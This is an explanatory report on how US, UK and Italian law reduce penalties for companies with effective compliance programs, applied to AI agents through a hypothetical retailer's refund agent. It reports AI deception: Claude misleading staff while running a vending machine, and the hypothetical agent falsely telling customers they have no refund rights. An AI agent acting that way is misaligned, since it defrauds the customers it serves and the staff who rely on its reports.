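# Penalty Reductions for Companies with Effective Compliance Programs around AI Agents

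## Why companies answer for their AI agents, and what compliance credit is

Compliance credit is leniency for a company that broke the law but had already made an organised effort to obey it. Many legal systems offer some version of it. A company guilty of bribery or fraud may pay a smaller fine, or escape prosecution, if it had a good compliance program at the time. A compliance program is the set of people, rules, controls and checks a company uses to try to prevent, detect and correct breaches of law. A bank's program, for instance, typically includes staff who screen payments, limits on gifts to officials, a telephone line for reporting misconduct and auditors who check whether these measures work.

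Lawmakers and prosecutors designed these rewards with human employees in mind. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions such as sending messages, moving money or running code. An agent can break the law, much as an employee can. But a company can record nearly everything an agent does and switch it off at once, which it cannot do with its staff, so these rewards might work especially well for agents. That depends first on how a company becomes liable for an agent's actions, because a reduction is worth nothing to a company that owes no penalty.

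### Agents, deployers and developers

An AI agent, unlike an ordinary chatbot, can take actions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, defines AI agents in its foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". A system that plans a series of steps, calls on other software and makes a payment meets this definition, but an assistant that searches the web to answer a question does not. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents work with only limited human oversight.

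Gardhouse and colleagues open with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and at times misled the staff. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the examples are relevant to liability because nobody at either company chose any of these acts.

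An agent usually involves at least two companies, the developer that built the underlying model and the deployer that uses the agent in its business. Often a software vendor adds tools and instructions to the developer's model and sells the finished product to the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of these firms knows. A deployer reads its customers' complaints but knows little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may never hear of the complaints.

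Suppose a retailer sells clothes and household appliances online to customers in the United States and the United Kingdom. It buys an AI agent from a vendor to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and pays or refuses. Later, it begins falsely telling customers that they have no right to a refund. Nobody at the retailer told it to. Some customers argue, but many believe the agent and give up, and the retailer keeps their money.

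In the UK, the agent's false statement would often be about statutory rights, since buyers can reject faulty goods and can cancel most online purchases within a short period without giving a reason. US federal law gives buyers no general right to return goods because they changed their minds, so the agent's statement would be false mainly where it contradicted the retailer's returns policy, a warranty or state law.

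### How a company comes to be liable

A company acts only through others, so the law needs rules for deciding whose acts count as the company's. The oldest is vicarious liability, which holds one party responsible for another's wrong because of their relationship. An employer must compensate people whom its employees wrongfully injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and controls how employees do it. Without the rule, a company could also avoid liability by giving its riskiest jobs to employees who have no money to pay a claim.

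US federal courts apply the same idea to crime. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates, and since then a company has been guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company is guilty even if it forbade the conduct. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent, against instructions, threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business. This strict rule is a large part of why compliance credit matters in the United States. A good program does not make the company innocent, but prosecutors and judges can treat the company more leniently because of it.

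English criminal law was traditionally narrower. For offences that require a guilty state of mind, a company was guilty only if one of the few people who directed it had that state of mind. In 2023, Parliament widened this group to include senior managers for economic crimes such as fraud.

AI agents make it harder to prove the state of mind that a crime like fraud requires. If a refund clerk lies to customers to save the retailer money, a US prosecutor can attribute the clerk's intent to defraud to the company, but if an agent produces the same lie, there may be no human intent to attribute. The retailer may then not have committed fraud, even if many customers lost money. That changes once a manager learns what the agent is doing and lets it continue, because the prosecutor can then point to the manager's knowledge.

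US lawyers have discussed this difficulty most in relation to hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises Bloomberg interviews with legal experts. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer would be blamed for an agent's intrusion. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Zweifel-Keegan, in the October 2026 column *A view from DC*, reports similar testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Paul Ohm of Georgetown University. Ohm does not regard agents as independent of their creators, but he sees a problem in the wording of the statute, which covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer.

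Civil law depends less on anyone's intentions. Some of its rules are fault-based: the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A Canadian tribunal applied such a rule to Air Canada in 2024, after the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that it was possible to claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered compensation, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. (The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent, but the argument would have failed just as badly for one.)

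Other civil rules are strict, meaning that the company is liable whether or not it took care. Two proposals in Congress in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the contrast, although both concern developers, not deployers. As Stanciuc describes them, the fault-based proposal, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The strict one, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

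The refund agent falls mostly under the strict kind of rule. In the United States, the central provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The test does not require intent. A false statement that the customer has no right to a refund is plainly material, and a reasonable consumer would tend to believe it because it comes from the shop.

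The effect of a compliance program therefore depends on the liability rule. Where liability depends on fault, careful testing and monitoring are evidence that the company was not at fault, and the program may defeat the claim without any special doctrine of credit. Under a strict rule, the same evidence is irrelevant to liability and can help the company only if someone with power over the penalty, or over the decision to bring a case, chooses or is required to consider it.

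### What regulators have said about agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, has taken the position that a company answers for its agents under existing consumer law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, stated this most clearly at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to the columnist Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson criticised language that treats agents as if they were people, calling it an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will in practice need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task and within what limits, but the FTC has not made this a rule.

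These spoken remarks by one official do not bind the Commission or a court. The comparison with a tool is also weakest in the case that matters most here, where the retailer never told its agent to mislead anyone. Even so, the conclusion seems right for Section 5, because deception does not depend on what the company intended.

The Commission's written position is narrower. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI systems. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal expressly rules out any exemption from Section 5 for AI products. It is aimed mainly at companies that claim to give users the best answer while secretly steering the output towards some other objective. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, explains in *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* that under the proposal, wrong output caused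 by a model's technical limitations does not by itself raise a Section 5 problem. This should not reassure the retailer much, because the proposal concerns what AI companies claim about their products, whereas the refund agent makes claims about the customer's rights against the shop.

In the UK the most direct statement comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business can often avoid liability for the wrongs of an independent contractor, but the CMA does not let a retailer treat an agent it bought from a vendor as one. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or up to £50 million for a retailer turning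 over £500 million, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

The CMA uses refunds as a worked example. It advises the business to take account of customers' statutory and contractual rights when setting up the agent. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions if, for example, the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns period. These steps amount to a small compliance program, but the CMA offers no penalty reduction for them in the guidance and repeats that the business will be responsible if the agent does something illegal.

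The refund agent also reads names, addresses and order histories, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, oversees its use of that data. In a January 2026 report, the ICO stated that organisations "remain responsible" for the data protection compliance of agents that they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems, though it described its thinking as early. On 8 October 2026, after incidents in which agents under test had reached external computer systems, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

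On the same day, the ICO asked companies for evidence of how they keep agents within the law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a non-binding 37-page document covering matters such as security, accountability and automated decisions. The ICO will use the answers to prepare a statutory code of practice, which it will take into account when it enforces the law. The code could therefore become the first description in UK data protection law of a good compliance program for agents.

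All four members of the DRCF agree that existing UK law applies to agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility, although they present the paper as a basis for discussion and not as policy. They also point out that one retail assistant could concern several of them at once. A retailer might therefore receive leniency from one regulator and the full penalty from another.

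### The four forms of credit

The simplest form of compliance credit is a smaller fine. The finding that the company broke the law stands, but a judge or regulator reduces the fine because of its compliance program. This clearly helps a company facing a CMA fine. It helps less under Section 5, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act alone. FTC civil penalties mostly apply when a company breaches an earlier order or a specific rule.

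A declination goes further, because the prosecutor decides not to charge a company that could have faced charges. Avoiding a conviction can matter more to the company than the fine, since a convicted company may lose government contracts or a licence. Prosecutors usually want something besides the compliance program in return, such as a prompt report of the violation and repayment of the profits. Declinations are discretionary, so a company cannot count on one in advance.

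A complete defence frees a company from liability if its compliance program was good enough. Some statutes, such as the UK's bribery law, provide one. It is normally an affirmative defence, meaning that the company must prove its program met the standard. For the retailer, this would be the most valuable form of credit but also the most demanding, because a program that fell just short would earn no credit.

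The last form changes who must prove what. A law might presume, for example, that a deployer with a recognised program took reasonable care, and leave the customer or regulator to prove otherwise. With agents, this could decide many cases, because a customer who receives a false answer sees only one conversation, while the retailer holds the records of all of them, along with the agent's instructions and any test results. If the customer must prove carelessness without access to that material, the presumption may protect the retailer nearly as well as a defence would. Under UK data protection law, by contrast, an organisation must both comply and be able to demonstrate that it does, as the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains.

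Supporters of compliance credit expect it to reward companies for policing themselves, while sceptics expect it to reward them for merely appearing to. The retailer could do either. It might have an experienced employee read a sample of the agent's refusals every week, discover the false statements within days and repay the customers. Or it might appoint a head of AI compliance, buy monitoring software and adopt a policy on responsible agents, but never read any of the refusals. The second program could easily produce more paperwork, and a regulator who judged by the paperwork would give it the larger penalty reduction.

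## How US sentencing rules and prosecutors reward a compliance program

A US judge who sentences a company for a federal crime can reduce the fine if the company had an effective compliance program when the crime happened. A points system in use since 1991 determines the size of the reduction. Many companies are never sentenced, because prosecutors settle the case or decide not to bring charges. Prosecutors also consider the compliance program, and they use the same points system to calculate the fines they negotiate.

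### The fine formula

The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes the guidelines that federal judges consult when sentencing. Chapter Eight covers companies and other organisations. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) describes how the Commission developed that chapter. A 1986 draft offered two approaches to fines, one emphasising the company's culpability and ability to pay, the other the harm it had done and the likelihood of detection. A discount for compliance programs was first suggested a few years later, at public hearings. The Commission took up the idea because it wanted to give companies a financial reason to police themselves.

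Judges must calculate the fine range under the guidelines, but since a 2005 Supreme Court decision they have been free to impose a fine outside it. The formula covers only some offences, such as fraud, bribery, price-fixing, money laundering and tax crimes. It does not cover environmental crimes, for which judges set the fine under more general statutory rules.

The judge first sets a base fine, which reflects how serious the offence was. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the November 2025 edition of Chapter Eight, this is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain, or the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table runs from $8,500 to $150 million. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, include adjustments for inflation,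 so these figures have probably risen since.

Next comes the culpability score, which fixes how far the judge multiplies the base fine up or down. Every company starts with 5 points. The judge then adds:

- 1 to 5 points if people with authority in the company took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it, with more points for larger companies and more senior people;
- 1 or 2 points for a recent record of similar misconduct;
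- 1 or 2 points if the offence violated a court order or a condition of probation;
- 3 points for obstructing justice.

The judge subtracts 3 points for an effective compliance program and separately subtracts points for how the company behaved after the offence. This second reduction is 5 points if the company promptly reported the offence before any imminent threat of exposure or investigation, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. It is 2 points if the company cooperated and accepted responsibility but did not report the offence, and 1 point if it only accepted responsibility.

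The score determines two multipliers, one for the bottom of the fine range and one for the top. For scores from 1 to 10, the lower multiplier is 0.2 times the score and the upper one is 0.4 times the score, so a score of 5 gives 1.0 and 2.0. Scores above 10 have the same multipliers as 10. At 0 or below, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.20.

Because the multipliers rise in a straight line, taking three points off the score saves a company the same amount of money whether its score is high or low. But as a share of the fine, the saving is 3 divided by the original score, so it shrinks as the score rises.

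### The retailer's fine

Suppose some junior supervisors at the retailer read the complaints about its refund agent and realise it is misleading customers, but let it carry on because refund costs have fallen. A fraud charge requires human intent, and their knowledge meets that requirement. Suppose also that the base fine is $10 million.

With no additions or subtractions, the retailer's score is 5 and its fine range is $10–20 million. Credit for its compliance program lowers the score to 2 and the range to $4–8 million, a cut of 60%. If the retailer had obstructed the investigation, its score before the credit would have been 8. The same three-point credit would have lowered the range from $16–32 million to $10–20 million, a cut of only 37.5%. The table below shows the effect at several scores.

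| Score before credit | Fine range before credit | Fine range after credit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20–40 million | $14–28 million | 30% |
| 8 | $16–32 million | $10–20 million | 37.5% |
| 7 | $14–28 million | $8–16 million | 43% |
| 5 | $10–20 million | $4–8 million | 60% |
| 3 | $6–12 million | $0.5–2 million | 83–92% |
| 0 | $0.5–2 million | $0.5–2 million | None |

The score of 5 applies only if the supervisors are not "substantial authority personnel", the guidelines' term for people who exercise substantial discretion on the company's behalf. The term covers plant managers, sales managers and anyone who can set price levels, and it might well cover a supervisor who could rewrite the refund agent's instructions. If it did, a retailer with 50 or more employees would receive 2 extra points, for a score of 7, and the judge would presume that its compliance program was ineffective.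 If the retailer rebutted that presumption, the credit would cut its fine by 43%.

The retailer's response after discovering the offence can matter more than its compliance program. If it cooperates and accepts responsibility, its score falls from 5 to 3, and the program credit then removes most of the remaining fine. If it also reports the offence before anyone else is about to expose it, its score falls to 0 without the program credit. For a company with a clean record and no senior involvement, the three-point credit then doesn't change the fine range, although a judge should still consider a score below 0 when choosing a fine within that range. The program would still have been useful if that was how the retailer discovered the offence in time to report it.

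The credit does not reduce what the company owes its victims. Judges order restitution where they can, and they add to the fine any gain the company has not otherwise repaid. If the retailer had kept $8 million that belonged to its customers, the credit would cut its total bill from $18–28 million to $12–16 million, or by 33% to 43%. Whether that makes self-policing worthwhile also depends on what the program costs and how likely the authorities are to discover the offence.

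A program can also spare the company court supervision. The judge must put a company on probation if it has 50 or more employees and no effective program at the time of sentencing.

### The seven elements of an effective program

To earn the three points, a company needs a program that is "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". A program can pass this test even though it failed to stop the offence in question. Without that allowance the credit would be useless, since every company that asks for it has committed a crime. The Commission sets seven minimum requirements:

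1. The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board understands the program and oversees it, a senior manager has overall responsibility for it, and whoever runs it from day to day has adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal or similar conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
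4. It trains its directors and employees and, where appropriate, others who act for it.
5. It monitors and audits for criminal conduct, periodically evaluates the program, and gives staff a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation.
6. It enforces the program consistently, with incentives for following it and discipline for people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them.
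7. After it detects a crime, it responds appropriately and takes reasonable steps to prevent a repetition, changing the program if necessary.

The company must also assess its risks from time to time and adjust the program to them. For example, the Commission says that a business whose sales staff have some freedom in how they describe a product must have procedures designed to prevent and detect fraud. A retailer that lets an AI agent tell customers their rights runs much the same risk, so a program that covered its human sales staff but not the agent would have an obvious gap.

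How much a company must do depends on its size. A small business can train people in informal staff meetings and monitor them by walking around, while the Commission expects a large one to have formal systems and spend more. Failure to follow industry practice or applicable regulations counts against the company, as does a second offence similar to an earlier one.

The commentary to the original 1991 guidelines contained an early version of the list. Grilli and colleagues explain that the Commission made the list a separate guideline in 2004, after Congress had told the Commission to review the punishment of corporate crime. The Commission also strengthened the duties of boards, made training a requirement, and added a duty to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and compliance with the law. That last duty may be the hardest to assess, because a judge can check whether a company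 held a training course much more easily than whether its managers wanted employees to learn from it.

### How a company forfeits the credit

A company with all seven elements can still lose the three points if it becomes aware of an offence and unreasonably delays telling the authorities. It has a reasonable period to investigate first, and it need not report anything if it reasonably concludes that no offence took place. The rule does not specify whose awareness counts. In the retailer's case the supervisors knew from the start but their superiors did not, so a prosecutor and the retailer could easily disagree about when the company became aware.

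The company also normally loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The same applies to the people who run the compliance program and to managers who control a unit of 200 or more employees. In companies with fewer than 200 employees, a senior person's involvement creates only a presumption that the program was ineffective, which the company can rebut.

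Condoning an offence means knowing about it and not taking reasonable steps to stop it. Wilful ignorance means failing to investigate when the known circumstances would lead a reasonable person to do so. A head of customer service who saw refund refusals triple in the month after the agent was deployed, and never asked why, might meet that definition.

Since 2010 there has been an exception. A company can keep the credit despite senior involvement if it meets four conditions:

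- the people who run the compliance program report directly to the board or one of its committees;
- the program detected the offence before outsiders did, or were reasonably likely to;
- the company promptly reported the offence to the authorities;
- nobody with operational responsibility for the program took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it.

The exception is sensible because a compliance officer who catches a senior executive has done the most difficult part of the job, and denying the company credit for that would give it a reason to keep quiet. To qualify, the company must show that its program caught this particular offence, whereas the ordinary rule requires only that the program be generally effective.

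### The decision to prosecute

A judge does this arithmetic only after a prosecutor has decided to bring charges. The Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for federal prosecutors, lists the factors to weigh when the suspect is a company. They include how serious and widespread the offence was, whether managers were complicit, the company's record, and whether the company disclosed the offence, cooperated and repaired the damage. Prosecutors also consider the harm a conviction would do to employees, shareholders and others who were not to blame, and whether a civil penalty or prosecuting individuals would be enough.

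The compliance program is one of these factors, and prosecutors consider it both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they make the charging decision. The sentencing credit depends only on the program at the time of the offence. If a retailer had no checks on its refund agent in January, when the agent began misleading customers, it could not earn the three points by installing some in June. Those checks could still improve its position with a prosecutor deciding in September whether to charge it.

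Prosecutors judge programs using the *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, guidance that the department first published in 2017. They consider whether a program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to work, and whether it works in practice. The retailer might satisfy the design test with a sound written procedure for reviewing the agent's refusals, but fail on resources because it gave the job to one employee who already had another. It might satisfy both tests and still fail on practice if the employee reported the false statements and nobody corrected the agent.

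The department added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors should ask whether the company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses in its business and its compliance work, and how it guards against unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. They should also ask whether the company tests and monitors the technology to confirm it works as intended, what standard of human decision-making it measures the technology against, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values. The document's definition of AI includes systems that operate without human oversight, so it covers AI agents. In December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) issued separate guidance on compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

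The question about speed is the most useful of these for a company that deploys agents, because an agent can repeat the same false statement to thousands of customers before anyone notices. Prosecutors have no points table for scoring the answers, and the 2024 document does not specify how many days is too many. A company can use the document to prepare for a meeting with prosecutors, but not to calculate how much its program will reduce a penalty.

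### The Corporate Enforcement Policy

Companies can predict the value of self-disclosure much better. On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy. Until then, different parts of the department had their own policies. According to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026), the new policy applies to all corporate criminal cases except certain antitrust violations, and closely resembles one the Criminal Division issued in May 2025.

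The best outcome is a declination. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company qualifies if it voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully, and repairs the damage in a timely and appropriate way, and if there are no aggravating circumstances. It then pays no penalty and does not have to accept a monitor, an outsider who would check its compliance for years. If there are aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or widespread misconduct, prosecutors have discretion. Under the 2025 policy, a company that received a declination still had to give up its profits from the offence and compensate the victims.

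Some companies come close to these terms but miss them, for instance by reporting in good faith after prosecutors had already heard about the offence. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that prosecutors offer these "near miss" companies a non-prosecution agreement, under which they bring no charges as long as the company keeps its promises. The National Law Review reports that the fine is also reduced by 50% to 75%, whereas the 2025 policy fixed the reduction at 75%. The new policy also accepts some disclosures that a company made first to a civil regulator or a state or local authority, which could help a retailer whose lawyers went to the FTC first.

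For all other companies, prosecutors choose the settlement's form, length, compliance obligations and penalty, as Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains.

Prosecutors take the near-miss reduction from the bottom of the sentencing range, so the culpability score still affects the fine. If the retailer cooperated and accepted responsibility, its score would be 3 and the bottom of its range would be $6 million. A near-miss reduction would cut the fine to between $1.5 million and $3 million. If the retailer had also earned the compliance program credit, the bottom of the range would be $500,000 and the fine would be between $125,000 and $250,000.

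But a company can receive a declination even if its compliance program was poor at the time of the offence, provided it discovers the misconduct, reports it quickly and then builds a better program as part of its remediation. If a customer or journalist reaches the prosecutors first, the company can miss out even if its program was excellent. The largest reward in the federal system is therefore for disclosure, and a compliance program helps a company earn it mainly by finding misconduct early enough to disclose.

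The department's National Fraud Enforcement Division, which the White House established in April 2026, now handles many of these decisions. Sidley's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Issues Inaugural Memorandum* describes the enforcement priorities that the division's head, Colin McDonald, announced that August. McDonald's *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (2026) opens with the cost of fraud to the federal government, which the Government Accountability Office estimates at $233 billion to $521 billion a year.

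A second memo followed at the beginning of October. According to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*, it instructs the division's prosecutors to follow the department's wider policies on companies, so the March policy's terms for disclosure, cooperation and repair apply. The memo also affects which cases they are likely to bring. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that prosecutors "must place great weight" on a list of factors, including whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offences. A case against a retailer that wrongly refuses refunds on toasters would involve none of these, so the retailer may be less likely to face charges and therefore have less to gain from compliance credit.

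The same memo could make discovery more likely. *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that the division will create a program to encourage substantial tips about business fraud. A colleague of the retailer's supervisors might then go directly to the government, and the retailer would have to report first if it wanted a declination.

### How often companies earn the sentencing credit

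Grilli and colleagues found that of the 4,946 organisations federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, only 11, or about 0.2%, received the three-point reduction for an effective compliance program. 89.6% had no compliance program. The five-point reduction for self-reporting was also rare, at 1.5%.

The 0.2% figure somewhat understates the success rate because it includes organisations to which the fine formula did not apply. A better comparison comes from fiscal 2025, when courts sentenced 110 organisations and used the formula for 36, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's summary *Sentenced Organizations*. One of those 36, or about 3%, had an effective program. With so few cases, one more or one fewer would change the rate considerably.

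A more detailed U.S. Sentencing Commission table for the same year lists the other 35 as having no program, and records no company as earning the self-reporting reduction. The table has no separate category for programs that existed but failed the test, so some of the 35 may have had such a program. That seems fairly likely, since 19% of all organisations sentenced in 2025 had at least 1,000 employees, and few companies of that size have no compliance staff.

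The credit is rare partly because of which organisations get convicted. Of those sentenced between 1992 and 2021, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees, and businesses that small often have no formal program. In many of the other cases, people with authority were involved in the offence, which puts the credit at risk. Such people were involved at 24 of the 36 companies sentenced under the formula in 2025.

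The Commission's figures also have a selection effect, because they count only convictions. They leave out companies that obtained a declination, a non-prosecution agreement or a deferred prosecution agreement (in which prosecutors file charges but suspend them), and a company with a good program is more likely to get one of these outcomes. These outcomes are also common. The lawyer Sean Tonolli counts 15 corporate enforcement actions in 2025 by the Fraud Section, which then handled many of the largest cases. Three were indictments, and the other 12 were settlements or declinations, including at least one of every available type. Of those 12, only the guilty pleas would appear in the Commission's figures.

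A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 500 companies commit offences, and 100 of them have good programs. Prosecutors settle with or decline to charge 95 of those 100 and half of the other 400. Judges would then sentence 205 companies, of which 5 (about 2%) had good programs, compared with 20% of all the offenders. Both percentages leave out companies whose programs prevented an offence.

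The figure of 11 in 4,946 does not prove that compliance credit fails or that programs keep companies out of court, although the Commission leans toward the second view. Grilli and colleagues write that the lack of an effective program "may be a contributing factor to criminal prosecutions". Supporting that claim would require knowing how many companies of similar size and in similar businesses had no program and were never prosecuted. If nine in ten small companies have no program, chance alone would produce about the same result as the finding that 89.6% of convicted organisations, most of them small, lacked one.

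## Laws that make a good program a defence

The US sentencing credit helps a company only after a conviction, and a declination depends on a prosecutor's judgement. Some legislatures have gone further and made a good compliance program a complete defence. Others offer a smaller statutory reward, such as protection from one kind of damages. These laws differ most in how they define a good program. Some name a published standard that the company must follow, while others leave a court to decide what was reasonable.

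### The UK offences of failing to prevent a crime

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe to win business or an advantage for the company. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew about the bribe. The company has a complete defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery. If it cannot, it faces an unlimited fine.

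The act does not define "adequate". Ministry of Justice guidance from 2011 sets out six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from top management, risk assessment, checks on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring and review. A company that follows the guidance can still be convicted, because the jury decides whether its procedures were adequate.

In the best-known contested case, the defence failed. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, discovered that its managing director had bribed a client's project manager, and reported this to the authorities. At its trial in 2018, the firm relied on its general policies on honesty, its payment controls and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts. It argued that a small firm in one open-plan office needed nothing more. The jury convicted the firm, but the judge imposed no punishment because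 it was by then dormant and had no assets. Most other section 7 cases have ended in guilty pleas or deferred prosecution agreements, and no company appears to have won an acquittal at trial with the defence.

Parliament used the same design for fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The offence of failing to prevent fraud came into force on 1 September 2025 and covers only large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. It applies when an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. Under Home Office guidance, a regulated company does not automatically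 meet this test by complying with its existing regulations.

The fraud offence is too new to have much of a record. A similar offence covering tax evasion took effect in 2017, and prosecutors brought the first charge under it only in 2025.

A retailer with a turnover of £500 million would probably be large enough for the fraud offence to apply, but its AI refund agent could not trigger the offence alone. Both the bribery and the fraud offence require a *person* who performs services for the company to commit the underlying crime. An AI agent is not a person in law, so if nobody at the retailer knows what the agent is doing, the offence does not arise and the retailer does not need the defence.

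If supervisors knowingly let the false statements continue in order to save the retailer money, as in the sentencing example, the offence could apply. The retailer would then have to prove that its procedures were reasonable, which would be hard if only those supervisors ever read the complaints.

### Italy's supervisory body

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 specifies in more detail what a company must prove. A company answers for listed offences that its people commit in its interest or to its advantage. If the offender was a senior manager, the company is liable unless it proves that:

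- before the offence, it had adopted and effectively implemented a compliance program suited to preventing offences of that type;
- a supervisory body with independent powers was responsible for checking that people followed the program and for keeping it up to date;
- the supervisory body did not neglect this work;
- the manager committed the offence by fraudulently evading the program.

If the offender was a more junior employee, the prosecutor generally has to show that poor supervision made the offence possible. This is sensible because junior employees, unlike senior managers, usually can't override the company's controls.

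Even if the defence succeeds, the court confiscates any profit from the offence. If a company had no program but introduces one before the trial opens, the court reduces its fine by a third to a half, or by a half to two thirds if the company also compensates the victims.

Companies have won with this defence, though not always quickly. The chairman and chief executive of Impregilo, a construction company, were accused of giving the market false information in 2002 and 2003. A Milan court acquitted the company in 2009 because of its compliance program. Italy's highest criminal court overturned that acquittal in 2013, partly because it doubted that executives who simply disregard a procedure have fraudulently evaded it. The same court upheld a final acquittal in 2022, almost twenty years after the alleged conduct.

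The decree, like the UK offences, assumes a human offender, although prosecutors need not identify that person. In 2025 the Italian parliament instructed the government to clarify how people and companies are liable for offences involving AI systems, taking into account how much control the people actually had.

### Safe harbours for data security

Companies that take sensible precautions can still suffer data breaches, just as they can still have problems with AI agents. Three US laws reward companies for taking precautions against breaches.

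| Law | When it applies | What the company must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | A tort claim that poor security led to a data breach | It had, and followed, a written security program that reasonably conformed to a listed framework | A complete defence to the claim |
| Connecticut cybersecurity act (2021) | The same kind of claim | It had, and followed, a written program that conformed to a listed framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
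| Federal health-data amendment (2021) | An investigation or audit under federal health-data security rules | It had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months | The regulator must consider a lower fine, an early end to the audit or milder settlement terms |

The listed frameworks include several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that publishes technical standards. When a framework changes, a company has a year to update its program in Ohio and six months in Connecticut. The Ohio defence does not cover breach of contract or enforcement by regulators. It would help the retailer if customers sued for negligence after the refund agent leaked their order histories, but not if the agent gave them false information about refunds.

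The twelve-month rule in the health-data amendment prevents a company from adopting a security program just after a breach and claiming credit for it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rules, explained in 2022 that a company must show it used the practices actively and consistently throughout the period, and that documents recording their adoption are not enough. The amendment also bars the department from increasing a fine because a company lacked these practices.

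There is little evidence of how well any of these laws work. Few if any companies seem to have won a reported case with the Ohio defence, perhaps because most breach lawsuits settle or fail for other reasons. The health department appears to have published little about how much the amendment has reduced particular fines.

### The US state AI acts

Texas comes closest to rewarding companies by statute for monitoring AI. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a company relying on internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

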